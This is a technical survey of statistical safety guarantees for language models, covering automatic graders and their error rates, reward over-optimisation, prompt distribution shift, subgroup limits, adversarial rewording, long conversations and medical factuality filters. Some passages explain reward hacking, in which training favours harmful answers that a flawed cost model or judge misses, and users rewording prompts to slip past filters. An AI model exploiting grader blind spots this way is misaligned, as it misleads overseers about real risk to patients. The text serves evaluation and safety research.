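Clinicians can't label millions of responses, so large tests depend on an automatic grader. A bound computed from the grader's scores applies only to the rate at which it flags responses, which can differ from the true rate of unsafe responses. Suppose a grader flags 4% of 10,000 responses as unsafe. The exact binomial bound shows, with 95% confidence, that it would flag at most about 4.3% of all responses. If the grader never flags a safe response but catches only half of the unsafe ones, the true rate is about 8%.

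The same limit applies to scores that researchers call calibrated. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict from the first few tokens of a response how likely the full response is to be unsafe. For each opening, they generate 16 continuations and use the share that a judge model labels unsafe as the training target. The model's predictions match these targets much more closely than earlier methods' predictions do. But if the judge consistently misses a kind of harm, the targets and the predictions will miss it too.

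### One cost model for training and testing

In HC-RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues use the same cost model to set the training limit and to score the test responses. Their theorem holds no matter how inaccurate that model is. The held-out prompts test whether a low average cost carries over to new questions, but not whether the costs are right.

Training adds to the danger because it searches for responses with low costs, including those whose costs are low by mistake. In this invented example, a model can answer a question about a drug in three ways, and the cost model wrongly gives the lowest cost to an answer that calmly states a wrong dose. Training here uses only the cost, with its weight λ equal to β, so it multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(−cost) and rescales.

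| Answer | Cost | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and careful | −1 | 49% | 30% |
| Correct but rude | +1 | 49% | 4% |
| Wrong dose in calm prose | −5 | 2% | 66% |

The average cost falls from −0.1 to about −3.6, so the model easily passes a safety test at a threshold of 0, even though its rate of dangerous answers has risen from 2% to 66%. Checking the cost model before training would probably have missed the problem, because the cost model ranks the two common answers correctly and the wrong dose is still rare at that point. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the least acceptable of three responses starts with a probability of 2% and has the highest reward.

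*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is wrong by a constant still ranks every response correctly, so picking the highest-scoring response does no harm. Similarly, an arbitrary offset in a learned cost doesn't change which answers to a prompt look better, though it can change the result of the safety test. Errors that favour particular responses, by contrast, can distort both training and testing.

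Pandit and colleagues argue that training on comparisons creates some of these errors. Five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five yes-or-no labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push the score of the least cautious safe response above zero, which marks it as unsafe. That error would make a model too cautious. They also report that Safe RLHF's cost model is sensitive to alarming words. This could be more dangerous, because training would favour harmful responses that avoid such words.

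### Evidence of over-optimisation

Researchers call this problem reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2023 by training models against one reward model and scoring them with a stronger one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the score from the first reward model kept rising as training moved the model away from its starting point, while the score from the stronger one rose and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that the stronger reward model stood in for human labels, so the experiment did not directly measure what people would have thought of the responses.

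*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the same pattern in medicine with a different type of grader. The reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The model was also scored on HealthBench-Hard, a separate medical benchmark that training did not optimise. Both scores rose at first. The benchmark score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72%. By step 600 the gap had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points, which puts the final benchmark score at about 28%. The loss is modest, and some of the gap exists because the benchmark is harder. But a developer who watched only the training score would have seen steady improvement for the last 360 steps. In a similar run on science questions, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak.

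A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, finds the pattern across several training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows it, but each round helps less than the last. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes research on choosing among several responses, where the true reward could rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the grader's errors relate to the responses that optimisation favours.

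HC-RLHF probably reduced harm in its published experiments, since GPT-4o mini, which wasn't used in training, also rated the trained model's responses as more harmless. That comparison doesn't show how often the model still gives unsafe responses, or whether that rate meets any limit.

Using a different grader for the safety test would help, but two graders trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments of the final system, adversarial prompts, and other safety tests. If people can label only a few hundred responses, a developer can still use those labels to measure the grader's errors and correct for them.

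### Converting the limit

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, present a test that does this. It relies on two error rates:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags.

If the model's true risk is R, the judge flags a share TPR of the unsafe responses and a share FPR of the rest, so the judged rate is

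R · TPR + (1 − R) · FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · R

As long as TPR is higher than FPR, the judged rate rises with the true risk. The limit α on the true risk therefore corresponds to a limit on the judged rate:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

The developer doesn't know TPR and FPR exactly, so the test estimates them and adds a margin:

1. People label a small set of the model's responses, and the judge labels the same responses.
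2. The developer estimates TPR from the n₁ responses that people called unsafe and FPR from the n₀ that they called safe.
3. The judge labels a much larger set of n_J responses.
4. The developer computes α′ and subtracts a margin for sampling error in both sets.
5. The model passes if its judged rate in the large set is below this cut-off.

The cut-off is

α′ − z · √(α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀)

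where z is 1.645 for δ = 5%. The first term under the root covers chance in the large set, and the other two cover uncertainty about the judge.

### A 5% limit and a 1% limit

Suppose the judge labels 10,000 responses. People label 500 others, 25 as unsafe and 475 as safe, and from these we estimate that the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05.

| | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Converted limit α′ | 9.25% | 5.85% |
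| Margin, in percentage points | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Cut-off for the judged rate | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Expected judged rate of a flawless model | 5% | 5% |

A model with a judged rate of 6% passes a 5% limit because most of the flagged responses are false alarms. Subtracting FPR from the judged rate and dividing by TPR − FPR gives an estimated true risk of about 1.2%. A developer who used the judged rate without correcting it would have rejected the model.

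At that risk, 500 randomly chosen responses would contain only about 6 unsafe ones. The developer must therefore have added unsafe responses to the human-labelled set to measure TPR more precisely. This is legitimate if the added responses are typical of the model's unsafe responses. But the developer can't use the judge to find them, because then the added responses would all be ones the judge can catch.

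With a limit of 1%, the cut-off is below the judge's false positive rate (FPR), so even a model that never gives an unsafe response would fail about four times out of five. Labelling more responses with the judge would hardly help, since nearly all of the margin comes from uncertainty about the FPR. If the developer knew both of the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be about 5.5% and the same model would pass 98% of the time. When the rates are estimated, people would have to label about 2,200 safe responses to give that model even a 50% chance of passing. With human labels alone, 299 responses are enough to support a 1% limit if none are unsafe.

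### How far the theorem goes

The abstract of *Noisy but Valid* claims finite-sample control of wrongful approvals, meaning that the error limit holds at any sample size. The theorem gives a weaker guarantee, limiting the probability of a wrongful approval to δ plus an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_J + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀, with an unspecified constant factor.

The error term matters most when human labellers find few unsafe responses. Suppose that a judge catches half of all unsafe responses and never flags a safe one, and that the human-labelled set contains only three unsafe responses. The judge will catch all three by chance one time in eight. When it does, the estimated TPR is 100% and its margin is zero. With 10,000 judged responses and a risk limit of 5%, the cut-off is then about 4.6%. A model with a true risk of 8% has a judged rate of 4%, so it passes. The test would therefore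 wrongly approve this model about 12.5% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation can be poor for very small sets and rare failures, and suggest using exact binomial bounds instead. One version computes lower bounds for TPR and FPR and an upper bound for the judged rate, each at δ/3. The developer puts the two lower bounds into the formula for α′ and approves the model if the upper bound on the judged rate is no higher than the resulting cut-off. The guarantee holds at any sample size because the chance that at least one of the three bounds fails is at most δ. In the example with a 5% limit, this version lowers the cut-off from 7.5% to roughly 6%, so the model with a judged rate of 6% might or might not be approved.

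The developer must also choose the judge using separate data. Trying several judges on the same human labels and keeping the most accurate one would overstate its accuracy.

### Experiments with real judges

Feng and colleagues tested their method on three public data sets. Small language models classified online comments from Jigsaw and tweets labelled for hate speech, and a wrong classification counted as a failure. On SafeRLHF data, a failure was a response from Alpaca-7B that people had labelled unsafe. The judges were open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The researchers drew the two sets 1,000 times for each setting, which checks δ far better than the 30 runs of HC-RLHF.

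They report that wrongful approvals stayed within 5%. The method approved more acceptable models than human labels alone when the judge was accurate, and fewer when it was poor. In a simulation with 100 human labels, a limit of 25% and a true positive rate of 0.95, the method had lost its advantage over human labels alone by the time the false positive rate reached 50%.

The experiments provide little evidence about strict limits. The simulation used a 25% limit, and one of the hate-speech classifiers was wrong on 41% of tweets. Rejecting such a classifier at a 1% limit is much easier than rejecting a model with a true risk just above 1%.

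The appendix also shows that error rates estimated from a small set are unstable. For the same classifier and judge, four sets of 25 human labels gave estimated false positive rates of 53%, 0%, 16% and 8%. Feng and colleagues picked these sets to illustrate disagreements between methods, so they are not typical. In the first set, the method approved the classifier at a limit of 30% even though its true error rate was 41%, while a test using only the human labels correctly rejected it. The judge had flagged only 44.7% of the large set, which is less than its estimated false positive rate of 53%. No true risk could produce that combination, so a developer who sees it should collect more human labels before trusting the test.

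The margins in these four examples match the formula only if the judge also labelled 25 responses. The judged rates are not multiples of 1/25, so the judge must have labelled more, and the calculation probably used the wrong sample size in one term. The four decisions would be the same with a large judged set. If the code for the main experiments had the same error, the method would have looked more cautious than it is.

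### When human labels alone do better

The test uses the human labels only to measure the judge. It ignores how many unsafe responses people found, even though a random set would give direct evidence about the model. Feng and colleagues show that for large samples their method approves acceptable models more often than human labels alone only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

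For a model just below the 5% limit, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is about 1.04 for the judge in the example, so human labels alone do better. With the same TPR, the judge would need an FPR below about 3.4% to be worth using.

A model with a true risk of 3% passes a 5% limit about 67% of the time when tested with 500 randomly chosen human labels and the exact binomial bound. Adding 10,000 labels from the judge and using the noisy test lowers this to about 50%. If the judge's false positive rate were 1% instead of 5%, the model would pass about 90% of the time. Because most responses are safe when harm is rare, a low false positive rate usually matters more in choosing a judge than the ability to catch slightly more harm.

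### Two other ways to use a judge

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for chance in the sample. Its estimate of the risk is

human rate + λ · (judged rate in the large set − judged rate in the human-labelled set)

Here λ is a weight, unrelated to the penalty for harm in training. Suppose that people label 500 random responses and call 3% unsafe, while the judge flags 8% of the same 500 and 7.5% of the large set. By the judge's ratings, the 500 responses are slightly worse than average, so the estimate should be a little below 3%. With λ = 1, it is 2.5%.

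The original method always uses a weight of λ = 1, while a later version, PPI++, chooses the weight that minimises the variance. For the judge in the example and a true risk of 3%, a weight of 1 makes the variance about 1.8 times as large as that of the human labels alone. The best weight is about 0.34, which reduces the variance by 29% and makes the estimate from 500 human labels about as precise as one from 700 human labels alone. In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, PPI methods usually approved more of the acceptable models than the noisy test did.

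However, the version of PPI++ they describe has the same flaw as the t bound when harms are rare. If people find no unsafe responses, the estimated risk, the weight and the standard error are all zero, so the model passes at any limit above zero.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to find the risk, TPR and FPR that together make all the human and judge labels most probable. It restricts TPR and FPR to ranges estimated from the human labels, by default 75% credible intervals, which would limit FPR to about 4.0–6.4% in the earlier example. The restriction matters most when human labels are scarce and could otherwise lead to implausible error rates.

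On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF data, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by more than 30% on SafeRLHF when human labels were scarce. The typical error fell by less than these figures, since a 9% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error only about 5% smaller.

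If the allowed ranges are fixed and wrong, they can bias the estimate however much data the developer collects. For rare harms, an error in FPR matters far more than an error in TPR. Suppose the true risk is 1%, TPR is 0.90 and FPR is 5%, so the judged rate is 5.85%. A simple correction that assumes an FPR of 4% gives an estimated risk of 2.2%. If it assumes 6%, the estimate falls below zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence that the model is harmless.

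Constrained maximum likelihood produces an estimate but no high-confidence guarantee, since it has no δ and no rule for approving a model. Shen and colleagues also use the same human labels to set the ranges and to fit the model, and their theory doesn't cover this reuse. A hospital could use the method to track a model's risk over time, but would need a separate test to approve the model.

### Errors that no correction repairs

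All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If people miss three in ten unsafe responses and never flag a safe one, a 5% limit on the unsafe rate they report allows a true rate of up to about 7.1%. A judge that misses the same responses will look more accurate than one that catches them, because the extra catches will count as false alarms. Feng and colleagues warn that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate. Their method also assumes that each response has one correct label, which is doubtful when even experts disagree.

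The correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the human-labelled set and the large set. Suppose a developer measures the judge's error rates on an older model's responses, gets the results in the earlier example, and then tests a new model. The new model's errors are subtler, and the judge catches only 40% of them. If the new model's true risk is 7%, its judged rate is about 7.45%, just below the 7.5% cut-off. The new model would pass about half the time despite exceeding the 5% limit.

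Training against the judge can cause this change, because the harmful responses that remain tend to be those the judge misses. People therefore have to label responses from each new candidate after its training is finished, which removes much of the saving that made an automatic judge attractive.

Differences between topics are less serious if both sets are random samples of the same model's responses. TPR and FPR are then averages over the topics, so the correction still works for the overall risk, but not for each topic separately. Suppose one unsafe answer in nine is about a dose, and a judge catches 50% of those but 95% of the other unsafe answers. Its overall TPR is 90%. Among 25 unsafe responses, only about three would concern doses, too few to measure the judge's accuracy on them. To set a limit on dosing errors, a hospital would have to label a separate sample of answers about doses.

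## When deployment prompts differ from the test prompts

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test or calibration prompts. Chittepu and colleagues state this assumption for HC-RLHF and acknowledge that its guarantee can degrade when it fails. The assumption can fail because language changes, users rephrase requests to evade detection, and harmful prompts that were rare during training can become common. Chittepu and colleagues leave these problems to future work. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026), which calibrates settings for generating text more quickly, has the same restriction, so anyone who serves a different distribution of prompts has to recalibrate before relying on its guarantee.

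### How far the risk can rise

Suppose a test shows that the risk is at most α for the kinds of prompts it covered, but a fraction ε of deployment prompts is of an untested kind. The test gives no information about those prompts, so in the worst case every one of them gets an unsafe response. The overall risk can then reach

(1 − ε)α + ε

With α = 1% and ε = 5%, the worst case is 5.95%. Tightening the test limit α to 0.1% takes ten times as many labels and only reduces the worst case to about 5.1%. If ε is 1% or more, no result on the tested kinds of prompts can support an overall limit of 1%.

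The mix of familiar prompts can also change. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows that the risk at a fixed threshold rises by at most the distance between the test and deployment distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of prompts. Suppose questions about side effects rise from 10% to 30% of a hospital's messages, while billing questions fall from 30% to 10%. The total variation is 20 percentage points, so a risk of 1% could rise to at most 21%.

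If no kind of prompt becomes more than B times as common, the risk has a tighter bound of Bα. Here, questions about side effects have become three times as common, so the limit rises from 1% to 3%. A developer who expects changes of this size can allow for the worst of them by testing against a limit of α/B. To keep the final limit at 1% with B = 3, the developer needs about 900 prompts without a failure instead of 299.

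Choosing ε or B before release is difficult. A developer can measure part of the change in prompts by counting topics in recent messages, which requires no labelled responses, but these counts don't measure changes in wording, length or language within a topic.

### A group that the average hides

Even when deployment prompts match the test prompts, a guarantee on overall risk can also leave a group of users unprotected. Suppose messages from people in crisis make up 0.5% of a hospital's traffic, and the model answers all of them unsafely and all other messages safely. Its overall risk is 0.5%, which is within a 1% limit.

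This model is more likely to pass a larger test because its overall risk is below the limit and more prompts measure that risk more precisely. With the exact binomial bound and 95% confidence, it passes a test of 1,000 prompts 44% of the time and a test of 4,000 prompts 98% of the time. If the hospital later links to the service from its emergency page and crisis messages rise to 3% of the traffic, the same model's overall risk rises to 3%.

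*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind. The models in the study read examples or documents from a user, some of them misleading, before answering. The method takes an answer from an intermediate layer if the model is confident enough at that layer. If the model is not confident enough at any layer, the method uses the model's answer without the user's material. *Learn then Test* sets the confidence threshold so that, on average, the material increases the error rate by no more than a chosen amount.

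The threshold was calibrated on an equal mix of correct and incorrect examples. Improvements from helpful material offset the damage from misleading material, so the average loss over the whole mix stayed within the limit even though, in some experiments, the loss on the incorrect examples alone exceeded it. A stricter version that counted improvements as zero loss also exceeded the limit on the incorrect examples in some cases. This can happen because the average still includes the examples with helpful material. If those make up half the mix and contribute zero loss, misleading material can cause a 10% loss in the other half and the average will still meet a 5% limit.

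### Separate limits for each group

The direct remedy is to test each group separately. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, the hospital would need 299 crisis messages with no unsafe response. Because crisis messages make up 0.5% of the traffic, it would have to sort through about 60,000 messages to find that many. A keyword search would be faster, but it could miss people who describe a crisis indirectly, and the model may handle their messages worst.

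The number of labels also depends on how the developer uses the results. As with separate limits for minor and severe harm, each test can use the full δ if the developer releases the model only when every group passes. A developer who wants to release the model for whichever groups pass has to divide δ among them. These are the minimum numbers of labels for ten groups with δ = 5%, if no response is unsafe:

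| Limit for each group | Release only if all groups pass | Release for the groups that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,990 | 5,280 |
| 10% | 290 | 510 |

Separate limits for each group also protect against changes in the groups' shares of traffic. The overall risk is the average of the groups' risks, weighted by those shares, so it cannot exceed the risk of the worst group. If every group meets a 1% limit, the overall risk stays within 1% however the shares change, provided that the prompts within each group stay the same.

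Giguere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, built a similar idea into the Seldonian framework. Their Shifty algorithms test whether a model will treat groups fairly in a population with different proportions of each group. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes two versions, one for users who know the new proportions exactly and one for users who know only a range for each. The algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on unfairness in the new population and returns no model if the bound is too high. Giguere and colleagues report that, in experiments with census data and university entrance exams, their models avoided bias under such shifts, while existing methods did not.

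The same calculation works for unsafe responses. Suppose the tests show a risk of at most 4% for crisis messages and 0.5% for all others, and the hospital expects crisis messages to make up between 0.5% and 5% of its traffic. The highest possible overall risk is

0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 0.68%

which meets a 1% limit. If the share could reach 20%, the highest possible risk would be 1.2% and the test should return No Solution Found. With δ = 5% divided equally between the two bounds, the hospital would need 91 crisis messages and 736 others, with no unsafe responses. This is affordable because the limit for crisis messages is loose, which the hospital might find hard to justify to those patients.

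### What separate thresholds achieved in practice

A filter can use a different threshold for each group if the system can identify the group before it answers. Wynn and colleagues could not do this because their system could not detect in advance whether a user's material was misleading.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions. The experiments used three small open models and school science questions from ARC-Challenge, with a limit of 10% wrong answers among the questions answered and δ = 5%. The calibration questions were split equally among the three difficulty levels, but half of the test questions were hard and only 17% were easy. The table shows how often the measured error rate exceeded 10% over repeated random splits of the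 data.

| Model | One threshold for all questions | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

A single threshold often exceeded the limit, but mostly not by much. For Qwen3-4B, the average error rate was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. The researchers had also defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which is the score the filter uses. When they used another model's confidence instead, a single threshold exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of the splits, and separate thresholds did so in 2% to 7%.

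Even without shift, the single threshold for Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 11% of the splits, more than twice the allowed δ. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. But a valid binomial bound holds at any sample size, so there are probably other causes. Their method picks the loosest of 100 thresholds that passes, without correcting for the search. The error rate measured in each test half is also noisy, so it can exceed 10% when the true rate doesn't.

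Their full method arranges the groups in a hierarchy. If a question doesn't meet the threshold for its own difficulty level, the system tries a threshold for a broader group. The method also divides δ among all the groups in the hierarchy. Without a shift, the full method never exceeded the overall limit for Qwen3-4B in 500 splits, but it answered only 48% of the questions, compared with 85% for a single threshold.

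Much of this protection came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues made a single threshold strict enough that the model answered the same share of questions as under the full method, it protected the worst group about as well in five of six comparisons. But they needed the full method's results to find that threshold, so a developer would also have to run the full method to choose it this way.

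### Reweighting the test results

If the developer knows how the mix of prompts has changed, they can reweight the old test results instead of labelling new ones. The estimated risk becomes

(1/n) · Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · Zᵢ

where Zᵢ is the harm score of the response to prompt xᵢ, and the weight w(x) is the probability of prompt x in deployment divided by its probability in the test. This is the same correction as in importance sampling, applied to prompts instead of responses.

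Suppose crisis messages rise from 0.5% to 5% of traffic. Each crisis message in the test gets a weight of 10, and every other message gets a weight of about 0.95. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the five crisis messages count as 50, and one unsafe response to any of them adds a percentage point to the estimated risk. Reweighting corrects the average, but the evidence about crisis messages still comes from only five prompts.

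*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* shows that the allowance for sampling error grows in proportion to the largest weight. A developer can cap the weights to stabilize the estimate, but this generally biases it. With a cap of 5, crisis messages would count as 2.5% of the traffic instead of 5%, so the estimate would understate the risk if those messages are the dangerous ones.

Reweighting also requires the model's risk on a given prompt to stay the same between test and deployment, which rules out using old results for a new model. Every kind of prompt in deployment must have had some chance of appearing in the test, because reweighting can't account for kinds of prompts that the test excluded.

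Nobody knows the probability of each possible message, so developers estimate weights for broad categories. *CORA* (2026), a method for controlling agents that operate phone apps, uses the app on the screen as the category. It weights each app by comparing its share of recent unlabelled cases with its share of the calibration set, and caps the weight. The paper does not claim that this restores the original guarantee unless the assumptions behind the weighting hold.

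In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who wants to guarantee that a system will answer at least a given share of users' questions and that the error rate among its answers will stay below a limit. Suppose the developer doesn't know the weights and knows only that no kind of question has become more than B times as common. They prove that no procedure can then reliably certify both guarantees over all such changes, however many labelled test questions and unlabelled user questions the developer has.

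A certificate becomes possible if the developer fixes a list of categories in advance and assumes that all questions within a category have the same weight. Liu and colleagues tested this approach in 1,024 simulated settings. Their procedure issued a certificate in 583 settings with exact weights but in only 8 with estimated weights, and none of the certificates were false. A simpler method that ignored errors in the estimated weights showed statistically clear violations in 662 settings. A method that guarded against a set of possible distributions issued no certificates.

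They also tried to transfer a certificate from SQuAD, a public set of reading questions, to NewsQA, another public set based on news articles. The procedure did not issue one. A later analysis suggested that no threshold could have met both guarantees on the NewsQA questions, so more data might not have changed the result.

### Changes to the system after approval

A developer can also invalidate a test result without any change in what users write. The developer usually adds a system prompt to the user's message, and may add search results or the output of tools such as a drug database. Revising any of these changes the text that the model responds to, and updating the model changes its responses.

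Salem and colleagues measured the effect of rewording the instructions. They calibrated a threshold for Qwen3-4B with a default template, then used the same threshold with two other templates, one in formal academic language and one that asked for explicit reasoning steps. They again set the limit at 10% wrong answers.

| Template | Wrong, old threshold | Answered, old threshold | Wrong, new threshold | Answered, new threshold |
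|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 87% | 7.3% | 87% |
| Formal | 7.8% | 90% | 7.8% | 90% |
| Reasoning | 20.3% | 67% | 6.7% | 36% |

Formal wording made almost no difference, but asking for reasoning nearly tripled the error rate, to about twice the limit. A developer could not have predicted from the two templates which one was safe to use with the old threshold. Recalibration brought the error rate back below 10%, but the system then answered only about a third of the questions.

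With the reasoning template, the old threshold also led the system to answer fewer questions than before. A developer who watched only the abstention rate would have concluded that the system had become more cautious and missed that its answers had become much less reliable.

Storing a model's weights with fewer bits makes it cheaper to run but changes its confidence scores. Salem and colleagues recalibrated at each level of precision, and the average error rate stayed below 10% for all three models. However, the share of questions answered sometimes fell sharply. Gemma-3-4B answered 29% of the questions at full precision and 6% with 4-bit weights. Salem and colleagues recommend recalibrating after any such change, although they don't report how the old thresholds would have performed.

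### Users who search for failures

A safety test assumes prompts are drawn at random, but an attacker chooses each prompt after seeing how the model answered the last one. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of producing an unsafe response, an attacker who tries 300 wordings has a 95% chance of getting at least one. The rule of three applies the same calculation to a tester's prompts.

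Once someone finds a wording that makes the model fail, they can reuse it or publish it. Its share of traffic may then rise from almost zero to several percent, and the model may fail on it nearly every time. Reweighting cannot help if the wording was not in the test, and no reasonable value of B covers a prompt that has become a million times as common.

Even without malicious intent, a patient who wants to hear that it is safe to stop a medicine may keep rewording the question until the model agrees. The patient then acts on the most permissive of many answers, while the test measured the risk of one answer to one random prompt.

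A developer can still test a fixed method of attack. Suppose testers make 299 independent attempts with it, each allowing the same number of tries, on requests drawn at random from a defined set, and none succeeds. The developer can then claim with 95% confidence that this method succeeds on at most 1% of such requests. The claim doesn't cover new methods, which attackers have an incentive to look for.

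### Long conversations

A user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so the distribution of later messages depends on the model. A developer therefore cannot collect one set of these messages and use it to test every candidate model.

Replaying old conversations doesn't make the test prompts match those in deployment. If a developer has a new model write only the final reply in logged conversations with an earlier model, the test measures how the new model continues the earlier model's conversations. A new model that encourages a user's false belief in its first reply might cause a much worse conversation, which the logs would not contain.

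The limit applies to each reply, so the risk over a whole conversation can be higher. With a 1% risk per reply, up to 10% of ten-reply conversations could contain at least one unsafe reply. If failures were independent, the share would be 9.6% for ten replies and about 39% for fifty. Failures may instead cluster in a few conversations, because the model's earlier replies are part of its input and it may repeat a mistake. For the same reason, 300 replies from 30 conversations do not count as 300 independent samples.

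A valid test would treat the whole conversation as one case. Testers would hold 299 separate conversations with the candidate model, and graders would mark a conversation as unsafe if any reply in it was unsafe. If no conversation was unsafe, the testers could say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of conversations like those in the test are unsafe. This is expensive because people have to take part in the conversations as well as read them. A language model could play the user at much lower cost, but the guarantee would then apply to simulated users, who may give up sooner or describe their symptoms more clearly than patients do.

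### Monitoring and re-testing

Wynn and colleagues warn that automatic risk control may give users a false sense of security if nobody monitors the system. A developer can monitor the risk directly by randomly sampling recent prompts each week and having people label the responses.

Monitoring after release limits how long a failure lasts but cannot replace the test before release. Suppose a hospital labels 100 responses a week and raises an alarm if three or more are unsafe. If each response has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, a false alarm occurs about once in 70 weeks. If that risk rises to 3%, the hospital has a 58% chance of noticing each week. At 1,000 questions a day, the model would then give about 210 unsafe answers a week, so several hundred patients might receive one before the alarm.

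Adding every week's labels to one running average would hide a recent change. If the risk is 0.5% for 50 weeks and then 5% for two, the average over the year is about 0.7%, and a confidence sequence for the yearly average could correctly stay below 1% throughout. The hospital therefore needs to look at recent weeks separately, using an alarm rule chosen in advance. If an automatic judge provides the labels, people also have to keep checking its error rates, since these can change as the prompts change.

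An alarm shows that something has changed, but a week without alarms does not show that the guarantee still holds. If a sample of 100 responses contains no failures, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 3%. To show again that it is below 1%, the hospital would need to label at least 299 new responses to current prompts, even if none were failures.

The same applies after every update to the model, system prompt or tools. If a developer plans 12 updates in a year and wants at most a 5% chance of approving any unsafe version, each test can use a δ of about 0.42%. Each update then requires at least 546 responses without a failure, or about 6,550 a year. A hospital that rents its model can reduce this work by asking the vendor to keep the version fixed between tests. If the vendor changes the model without notice, the hospital won't know when its guarantee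 stopped applying.

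## What the guarantees cover in medicine, mental health and law

Researchers have tried several of these guarantees on medical data, mostly to limit factual errors rather than harm in general. In mental health, developers have published measured failure rates and at least one upper bound from real conversations.

### Removing claims until the rest are supported

A long answer often mixes true and false statements, so a filter that blocks whole answers also discards much that the model got right. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete individual claims instead. Their method, conformal factuality, has five steps:

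1. A language model answers a question, and a second prompt splits the answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score, such as the number of times it appears in five further answers to the same question.
3. For each of n calibration answers, people label the claims. The developer then finds the lowest threshold from which every stricter threshold also leaves only supported claims.
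4. The developer sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new question, the system deletes every claim that scores below this threshold and merges the rest into an answer.

Here α is the largest tolerated share of answers with at least one unsupported claim. Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the claim that scores 3 is false. The threshold for this answer must be above 3, which also removes the true claim that scores 2.

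With 50 labelled answers and a target of 80%, the system uses the 41st-lowest threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 50, the threshold required for its answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places in the order, so the probability that it is no higher than the 41st is 41/51, or 80.4%. A target of 99% would require a 51st threshold, but there are only 50. A developer needs at least 99 labelled answers for a 99% guarantee.

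This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so the threshold from a particular set can miss the target. Mohri and Hashimoto split their data in half 1,000 times, and the measured rate of fully supported answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that spread comes from the small halves they used for checking. A developer who wants 95% confidence in the 80% target can use the 45th threshold instead of the 41st, because a threshold with a true failure rate of 20% would fail on five or fewer of 50 answers less than 5% of the time. With the higher threshold, the system deletes more claims.

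Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on biographies, search questions and mathematics problems. They labelled 50 answers from each set themselves because they had found many errors in crowdworkers' labels in earlier research. On the biographies, the share of answers with no unsupported claims rose from about 25% to 80%, but the system removed around half of the claims. On the mathematics problems, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the system removed only a tenth of the claims.

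None of the three data sets is medical, and deleting claims carries a particular danger in medicine. Suppose an answer says that adults can take a drug twice a day and that pregnant women must not take it. If the warning gets a low score, the system deletes it and keeps the dose. The answer still counts as correct because every remaining claim is true, but it could now harm a pregnant patient.

### Medical questions

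*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) applied the method to questions patients might ask about illnesses and drugs, using 2,354 questions for each calibration and 500 for each check. With that many calibration questions, a single threshold's true rate would usually fall within about 1 percentage point of its target, so the difference between an in-expectation and a high-confidence guarantee matters little here.

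The labels are a larger problem. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and also judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. The data set has gold-standard references from physicians for only 201 questions, and language models wrote many of the other references. The guarantee therefore limits how often GPT-3.5-Turbo judges a claim to be unsupported by the reference, which may differ from how often a doctor would judge a claim to be false.

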